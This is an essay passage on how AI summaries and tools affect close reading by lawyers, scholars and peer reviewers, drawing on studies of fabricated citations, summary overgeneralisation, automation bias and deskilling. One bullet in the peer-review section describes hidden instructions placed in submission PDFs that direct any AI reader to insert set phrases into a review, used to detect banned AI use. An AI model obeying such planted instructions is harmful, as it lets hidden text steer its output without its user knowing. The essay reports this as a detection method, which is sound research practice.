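Judges have made the same mistake. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank* (2026), India's Supreme Court considered a tribunal's order allowing an insolvency case to proceed. The order relied on six earlier decisions, three of which did not exist. The bank confirmed that its lawyers had never cited those three. They came from the tribunal's own research, and no one noticed until after a first appeal. The Supreme Court set aside the appellate tribunal's order.

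In another Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a trial court relied on four decisions that AI had invented. The Andhra Pradesh High Court noticed this in January 2026 but did not intervene, because it thought the trial court's reasoning was sound anyway. A false citation doesn't make a good argument bad, but the parties were entitled to a judge who had found out what the law was, and the fake decisions suggest that nobody had checked. The Supreme Court took the matter much more seriously, observing that a decision based on fake judgments is more than an ordinary error and raises questions of misconduct.

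American courts have also said that lawyers must read what they cite. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), after a lawyer cited a non-existent case from ChatGPT, the federal appeals court in New York held that the rule on signing court papers requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid.

### Lawyers who don't read and lawyers who can't

Fabricated citations are evidence that lawyers failed to read what they cited, but poor evidence that they have lost the ability to interpret cases. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, which takes no interpretive skill. The North Carolina prosecutor had presumably read thousands of real cases over 30 years, and the reported explanation was a backlog of work.

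*Mata* is a little harder to classify, because the lawyers had the invented opinions in front of them when they filed them, and a careful reader should have seen that the analysis made no sense. But misplaced trust in ChatGPT is a better explanation than lost skill, since Schwartz had practised for about 30 years and had started using ChatGPT too recently for it to have worn away any skill.

Suppose an AI-written brief states that the First Circuit decided the Maine overtime case because of a missing comma. The case and citation are real. If a lawyer reads the opinion and still doesn't notice that the judges found the comma inconclusive, that would be evidence of inability to read a case. Mistakes like this are also harder for courts to count, because someone has to read the case closely to find them. Midwest Frontier AI warns that AI tools misstate what real cases decided as well as inventing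 cases and quotations.

To distinguish weak reading skill from a failure to read, researchers could give lawyers an opinion and an AI summary of it that contains a planted error. Half of the lawyers would use the summary to write advice. The other half would have to read the whole opinion and earn a bonus for finding the error. Lawyers in the first group who miss the error may not have read the opinion. If many in the second group also miss it, the cause is more likely to be weak skill or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice.

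The remedies differ as well. Fines and suspensions give lawyers a reason to open the cases they cite, as would a proposal from an association of Indian Supreme Court advocates that lawyers certify they have personally verified every authority in a filing. A certificate would do little for a junior lawyer who reads the case but misunderstands it. They need practice and someone more experienced to point out the mistake.

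Lawyers who stop reading cases and statutes closely for long enough may become worse at it, and the risk is greater for juniors, who may never have been good at it. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar legal issues well enough to evaluate them, and that juniors struggle most. The essay is about why law firms have been slow to adopt AI, and the struggle it describes would exist even if AI had never weakened anyone's skill. Still, it suggests that telling juniors to check the AI's work will achieve less than the courts hope if the juniors don't yet know what a wrong reading looks like.

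## What AI summaries change in scholarship

Scholars are supposed to read what they cite, but many did not, long before AI. Showing that AI has made them worse readers requires knowing how well they read before.

### Unread citations before AI

The best-known estimate, from Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!*, is based on misprints in about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They found 196 citations with a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to mistype a four-digit page number the same way by chance, so most of the repeats must have come from people who copied the reference from another paper.

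The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, or about 3.4 each. Correct references presumably spread by copying at the same rate. So for every reference that someone took from the original paper there were about 3.4 copied ones, which means that about 1 in 4.4 came from the original:

share who consulted the original ≈ different misprints / all misprints = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

Correcting for misprints people make while copying, and for the limited number of citations, lowers the estimated share of citers who read the original to between 17% and 22%. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the share at only about 20%.

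Critics objected that someone can copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) admit in *Theory of citing* that they can't rigorously rule this out, but they think it unlikely. They had argued earlier that a person with the original open would probably notice the wrong page number. This argument is incomplete, because a physicist could have read Kosterlitz and Thouless as a student and copied the reference from the nearest list ten years later. But they also define "reader" generously, to include anyone who took the reference from a reliable database, whether or not that person opened the paper.

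Other problems make the figure less precise. Some authors repeated their own misprint in several papers, and correcting for this raises the estimate from 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprints and found that the citation database had introduced 16 of them. Estimates for twelve famous papers ranged from 11% to 58%. People are also more likely to find a little-known paper directly than through someone else's reference list, so the model's estimate of readers across a whole physics journal is about a third of citers.

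*Theory of citing* also describes a small study that is closer to a test of reading. The sociologists Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Their authors were quoting Ortega without checking the book.

AI summaries may therefore replace the copying of references to unread papers rather than careful reading. A scholar who cites a paper after reading an AI summary of it probably knows more about it than one who only copied the reference.

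### How a summary can widen a conclusion

An AI summary can misstate what a paper found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. One of the summarised texts reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at either of two weekly doses, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the doses, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

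Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had such a conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that had one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

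| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's main range of 26% to 73% is the increase over the original 20% for the last three models. Asking those models for accuracy made their summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the raters who help train models may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would teach the models to drop qualifications.

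They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

The test is strict and counts some harmless changes. According to one abstract, caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide summary could affect a prescription, but the test counts both the same. The percentages therefore show how often models widen a conclusion, but are a much weaker guide to how often they mislead readers.

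Later tests of newer models had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, and researchers found no invented or distorted information in 75 answers from each model. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 4%. Both models also left information out, and conclusions often become too broad because a qualification is missing. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred to report science in unquantified general statements, which the people surveyed disliked. Neither study repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test, and today's models are newer still, so the 2025 percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

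In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M.J. Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do, and may think they are exploring every reasonable question when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. Better summaries would not remove this worry. Messeri and Crockett did not measure this, and the experiments on students and web users give their argument mixed support, since some people overrated what AI had taught them and others didn't.

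### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), the largest study of what AI does to science, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and "follow-on engagement" was 22% lower. The study is often taken as evidence that scientists have stopped reading one another.

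To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a language model to place each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. They compared how widely batches of AI papers spread out with how widely batches of other papers did. AI research clustered in areas with plenty of data.

The researchers measured engagement by how often all the papers that cited the same earlier paper also cited each other. Suppose 50 papers cite a new method for predicting protein structures. Engagement is high if many of them also cite one another and low if they cite only the method.

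Citations don't measure reading, because people read papers they never cite and, if Simkin and Roychowdhury are even roughly right, cite many they never read. Engagement may also be low because the citing papers are on unrelated topics. A plant biologist and a cancer researcher, for example, may both use the protein method and have no reason to read each other's work. Hao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more topics than those citing other papers. But they also found pairs of very similar papers that didn't cite each other, which is better evidence that some researchers were overlooking relevant work.

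The study has even less to do with AI summaries. Most of the AI it covers is older machine learning, which scientists used to analyse data, and Hao and colleagues call their results on the chatbot era preliminary. They identified AI papers from titles and abstracts, so a chemist who had ChatGPT summarise the literature would normally be counted as not using AI. They also don't claim to have shown that AI caused the narrowing.

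### Where the saved time goes

In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross, Crockett and a colleague (2026) built a mathematical model that suggests scholars often won't use the time AI saves them to read more carefully. They assume that AI makes no mistakes and costs nothing, so any harm in the model comes from speed alone.

In the model, a researcher first spends time finding out whether a project is worthwhile. If it is, the researcher does the work that any publication requires, such as making figures, and then chooses how long to spend on improvements. Each extra week improves the paper by less than the one before. The best moment to stop is when another week on this paper would add less than a week spent on the next project:

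value of the project × improvement from a little more time = average return on the researcher's time

A made-up example shows how AI can increase a researcher's output while making each paper less thorough. Suppose all projects are equally valuable, finding one and doing the required work takes 8 weeks, and *b* weeks of improvement achieve *b*/(*b* + 2) of the paper's potential. The researcher gets the most done per week by spending 4 weeks on improvements, which achieves 67%. If AI cuts the 8 weeks to 2, the best choice is 2 weeks of improvements, which achieves 50%. The researcher then finishes a paper every 4 weeks instead of every 12, and the total value produced per week more than doubles.

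Duede and colleagues sum this up as doing "more, less well", but in their model papers become more thorough when AI speeds up the improvements themselves. In the example, doubling the speed of improvements while leaving the 8 weeks unchanged would raise the result from 67% to 74%. The effect therefore depends on the stage at which AI helps with reading. AI that quickly summarises the literature at the start of a project gives researchers a reason to spend less time on everything afterwards, including rereading the key sources. AI that helps them check their claims against those sources should have the opposite effect.

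The model contains no data, and it assumes that journals and employers keep rewarding people in the same way. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey by Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), gives some idea of what is happening. The 637 American and British scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This fits the idea that AI speeds up the early stages most and leaves more work for the later ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validation as science's new bottleneck. The survey, which Google and Google DeepMind helped run, relied on scientists' own estimates and didn't establish whether they spent any of the seven hours reading.

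### References to papers that don't exist

Courts and journals have had to deal with fabricated citations. A fabricated citation is better evidence that an author didn't read the cited paper than a copied misprint is, because the paper doesn't exist.

Fabricated references have risen steeply, according to two large counts. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some real references always fail to match, so they treated only the increase in unmatched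 references since chatbots arrived as fabricated, and estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025.

| Collection | What it holds | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, maths and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

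The two counts of fabricated references in PubMed Central differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team counted individual references that it had identified as fabricated, so it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if other kinds of unmatched reference had also become more common. The rise in fabricated references is well established, but the total could be off by a factor of ten or more.

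In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz describes starting the project after a near miss. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked the references, knowing that chatbots invent them, but a journal editor still found a fake that the chatbot had added. Topaz also says that review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, which is worrying because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews. When the team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Topaz adds that the study doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and weak checks by journals also contribute.

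Most of the affected papers in Zhao and colleagues' data contain only a few fabricated references. This looks more like many ordinary authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions than a few authors committing fraud. Journals rarely catch the problem. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

Fabricated references are also increasing at conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers containing them at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Some invented papers are attributed to real scholars. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly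 wrote to tell Sarah Richardson that a submission had falsely cited her.

Even on the higher estimate, fewer than 1 reference in 50 is fabricated, while Simkin and Roychowdhury thought that most citations of famous papers came from people who hadn't read them. Fabrications are therefore a small, visible part of the much older problem of citing work without reading it. They "may be a thing of the past", according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November. If software now looks up every reference before a paper goes out, the fabrications will disappear even if researchers read no more of what they cite than before.

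### Reviewers who read with AI

Peer reviewers are supposed to read a paper closely enough to find its flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Some reviewers had to work without AI. Others could use it to understand the submission and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the submission.

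Among the papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random 10% to reviewers who could not use AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed AI. The senior reviewers who oversaw the process also rated these reviews slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared after an adjustment for length.

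This is good evidence that allowing limited AI help did not make reviewers more generous or harsher on average, but it doesn't show much about how well they read. Reviewers could miss more errors in some papers and find more in others without changing the average, and nobody checked whether the reviews were correct. Many reviewers also ignored the rules, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

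The conference has three very different figures for how many broke the ban:

- Hidden instructions in the PDFs told any AI system that read them to put two particular phrases in the review. About 1.5% of the reviews under the ban contained both.
- In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI.
- A commercial detector, Pangram, classified only 52.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as written by a human.

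The hidden phrases catch only reviewers who upload the file and paste in the result, so 1.5% is far too low. The detector's figure may be too high, since detectors often classify human reviews polished with AI as AI writing. The survey probably comes closest, although it excluded the people the conference had caught. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), Pangram's maker estimated that AI had written about 21% of the reviews in full at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that such counts leave out many reviews that people and AI wrote together.

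How reviewers used AI matters more for close reading than how many used it. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 66.5% used it to understand the paper. Among reviewers allowed to use AI, 40.7% had it check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, which the rules prohibited. Some of the conference's area chairs, who weigh the reviews, also had AI combine them. These chairs may be reading AI summaries of reviews by people who had AI explain the paper.

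Reviewers were mostly positive about AI. Of those who used it, 76.3% said it saved time, and 83.7% said they checked its output very or extremely carefully. More felt that AI made them more engaged with the task (38.2%) than less engaged (9.1%). These answers deserve some scepticism, because an earlier experiment on peer review, cited by Kim and colleagues, found no relationship between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

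Peer review was not very reliable before AI either. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, researchers planted a flaw in a conference submission, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4 found some such flaws. A reviewer who uses AI as a second reader may therefore catch more flaws than a reviewer who reads alone.

### Historians, literary scholars and the unread archive

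A summary loses more in the humanities, where the exact words of a source are often the evidence. Historians also learn from things they were not looking for, such as the other items on a newspaper page. Lara Putnam (2016), in *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable*, warned that keyword search lets historians pull facts out of places they know little about, without the surrounding material they need to understand those facts. An AI system that reads the archive and returns an answer can remove even more context, because the historian may not even see the page containing the keyword.

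Technology has already changed which sources historians use. In *Illusionary Order*, Ian Milligan (2013) counted citations in Canadian history dissertations. Citations of the Toronto Star rose from 74 in 1998 to 753 in 2010, after its archive had become searchable online, although the number of dissertations was almost the same. The newspaper's importance to Canadian history had not grown to match. If AI systems can read some archives and not others, they could similarly shift research toward the ones they can read.

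The reply is that people were never going to read most of these texts. Franco Moretti (2005), in *Graphs, Maps, Trees*, points out that even 200 nineteenth-century British novels, more than most specialists know well, are less than 1% of those published. His answer was "distant reading", which uses computers to study patterns across thousands of books. Language models can go further by transcribing old handwriting and translating languages a scholar doesn't know.

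AI can create more close reading by giving scholars new text to read, and the Herculaneum scrolls are the best example. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 burned the scrolls so badly that unrolling them would destroy them. In a competition called the Vesuvius Challenge, entrants trained AI to detect ink in X-ray scans of a closed scroll, and by early 2024 they had recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters. Specialists in ancient papyri then read the text, which nobody had seen for almost 2,000 years.

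Relying on AI is different when it also supplies the interpretation. A historian who can't read Ottoman Turkish can now use AI to get a rough idea of what is in a thousand court records, which is better than ignoring them. But the historian can't tell whether a word in the original meant "servant" or "slave", and an argument might depend on the difference. A sensible compromise is to let AI find the ten records that matter and have someone who knows the language read those closely, which works only as long as people keep learning it.

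### What nobody has tested

No study so far seems to have tested whether scholars' reading skill has declined. Fabricated references and reviewers' use of AI can't show whether it has, because scholars, like lawyers, may still be able to read closely even when they don't.

One way to find out would be to adapt the planted-flaw experiment. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without AI for a year, then ask all of them to review, without AI, a new paper containing a planted flaw. The flaw would have to be easier to find than the one that 78 of 79 reviews missed, since a test that almost everyone fails can't detect a decline.

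A cheaper method would use papers that already exist. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) describes software that compares a paper's description of an earlier paper with the earlier paper's claims. Researchers could apply it to the same scholars' papers from before and after they began to use AI. If the descriptions became less faithful, that would be a warning sign. But AI may have written the later descriptions, so only a test without AI could show whether the scholars themselves had become worse readers.

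## Why people stop checking automated work, and what happens to their skill

Psychologists have spent decades studying the difference between failing to check automated work and being unable to check it, mostly in people who supervise machines, such as pilots, plant operators and doctors.

Several failures can leave the same mistake standing. Suppose an AI summary gives a lawyer the false claim that a missing comma decided the Maine overtime case:

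- With automation complacency, the lawyer doesn't open the opinion, because the last fifty summaries were fine.
- With automation bias, the lawyer opens the opinion and sees the judges' doubts about the comma, but decides that the AI probably understood the case better.
- With skill loss, the lawyer reads the whole opinion looking for errors in the summary, and still misses this one.

The client gets the same bad advice in all three cases. One way to tell them apart is to have the lawyer read the opinion without the summary. The complacent lawyer and the deferential one should then read it correctly, but the lawyer who has lost the skill will not. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make a similar distinction and add another case, the expert who still has the skill but hasn't been following the current situation.

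Complacency and automation bias overlap. Automation bias includes missing a problem that the machine fails to flag, and people may miss it because they took the lack of a warning to mean nothing was wrong or because they weren't looking at all.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation produces these failures is about process plants, where machines handle normal running and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement can make the person's job harder:

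1. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable. They leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate.
2. The operator now has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, and unused skills fade. An experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. But operators take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.
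4. Operators also need knowledge of the process. People build this up by making decisions and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
5. They need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
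6. Watching is difficult too. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
7. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions properly. The operator can only ask whether they look acceptable.

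Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also pointed out that the supervisors of the time were former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Law firms now have the same worry about junior lawyers. Some operators may have felt their own skills fading. At one plant, they switched the process to manual control on the night shift when no managers were there.

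This is a short theoretical paper, and some steps in its argument have better support than others. Experiments had already shown that attention lapses, but its claim about later generations was a prediction. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Step 5 applies to reading. A lawyer who knows a judgment only from a summary can manage until a judge asks about a passage the summary left out. The lawyer may be able to interpret that passage given enough time, but not while answering the judge in court.

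### Why a reliable machine gets less attention

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known experiments on complacency. Their 40 participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those.

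Some participants had a system whose reliability stayed constant, while others had one that switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. Those with the constant system caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those with the changeable system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the engine to watch, they caught nearly all the malfunctions with either system.

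These results suggest that people stop checking automated work because they have other things to do and the machine seems to be working well. Someone with many summaries to read before a deadline is therefore at greater risk of not checking them than someone with a single summary and plenty of time.

Checking a reliable machine less often is sensible up to a point. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less than they should have.

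Readers can also become more complacent while fewer errors get past them. Suppose one AI summary in ten is wrong and a reader catches 80% of the errors, so two bad summaries in every hundred get through. If a better model is wrong only one time in fifty, and the reader relaxes and catches a third of the errors, about 1.3 in every hundred get through. The danger comes when the model summarizes an unusual statute and its error rate goes back up without the reader knowing.

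Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected both teams and individuals, so adding a second checker does not fully solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both problems. A person can look directly at evidence that the machine is wrong without taking it in.

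Later work with doctors supports the finding about experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this and other medical studies and reports that wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

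### Doctors on their days without AI

The most cited evidence that AI use harms skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

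Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practiced for an average of nearly 28 years.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Sánchez points out that the season or a trend over time could also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

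A heavier workload is one plausible alternative explanation. The study reports 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed.

The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if AI had no effect, although it wouldn't explain why detection fell overall.

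The missed adenomas may also have been less dangerous. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But there were only about 40 to 50 of these in each period, too few to rule out a meaningful change.

Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so it is hard to believe they lost their skill in three months. A change in habit seems more likely. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far when AI was marking the screen. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may keep waiting when the AI is off, which would be closer to complacency than to skill loss.

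van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest another reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise that less and spend their attention on other things, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. This need not be harmful as long as the AI is there. But the Polish researchers found no improvement on unaided days that would make up for the missed adenomas.

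In the same exchange of letters, three of the Polish researchers replied that their study was a way of generating hypotheses. They also raised a problem with randomised trials that had found AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with doctors working without it. If the doctors in those trials also did worse on their unaided patients because they used AI on others, some of that gain only makes up for a loss that AI caused.

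A later Norwegian trial found no lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | When they worked without AI | What counted as a find | Before AI | After |
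|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | Between days with AI | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | After AI was gone | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Norway) | After AI was gone | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, which would fit the idea of a habit. Their reason is that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it.

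The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which may be where the Polish doctors did worse. AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which took them about two years on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

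Trainees may even benefit from using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to differences between the individuals.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

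Research on pilots is a better guide to which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

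Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. This suggests that supervising can preserve some skill if the supervisor keeps thinking about the job. But this is only a correlation. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, and some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

Other research supports this. Gan and Gan cite a review that found that unused cognitive skills decay faster than unused physical ones. They also describe a test in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, guided by instruments. Recent practice predicted how well they did better than total experience did. Aviation and nuclear regulators require recent practice for reasons like this.

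Close reading is more like working out an aircraft's position than holding it level. If the comparison holds, lawyers who stop reading cases would keep their speed and legal vocabulary longer than their ability to notice that an argument doesn't follow, so they would still look and feel competent as that ability declined.

### Readers who think they ignored the summary

Readers can also defer to a summary without realising it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then whichever of the two they hadn't seen. They rated the product after each step. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they contradicted each other half the time.

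AI summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. In the researchers' model, the shift was about 0.9 points when people saw the summary before the reviews and 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

The AI summary affected people's ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them.

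This conclusion may well be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers had not planned it, and they asked which source was more helpful, not which was more influential. The source that came first also had an advantage. If a positive summary raises someone's rating and four positive reviews then confirm it, the whole change is attributed to the summary, even though the person may be right that the reviews alone would have persuaded them.

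In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed how much difference a one-sided summary can make. They gave 2,004 American adults a page of mock search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone who saw a given topic got the same balanced mix of results. Some pages also had a summary of those results by GPT-4o, which had been told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

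People who saw a summary of benefits had more favourable attitudes than people who saw no summary (*d* = 0.25), and people who saw a summary of harms had less favourable ones (*d* = 0.27). Only the harm summaries clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page were somewhat more persuasive than those in the middle, but only for attitudes. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade.

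The summaries contained only information from the results below them, so selection and emphasis were enough to change people's minds. But Xu and colleagues didn't test one-sided summaries written by people, which might have been just as persuasive. They also measured attitudes right after people saw the page. Participants couldn't click on the results, so they had no chance to check.

People seldom check AI answers, even when they can. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The rate was much higher in the ChatGPT experiment, where about one person in four opened at least one link, but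 those people had a task to do.

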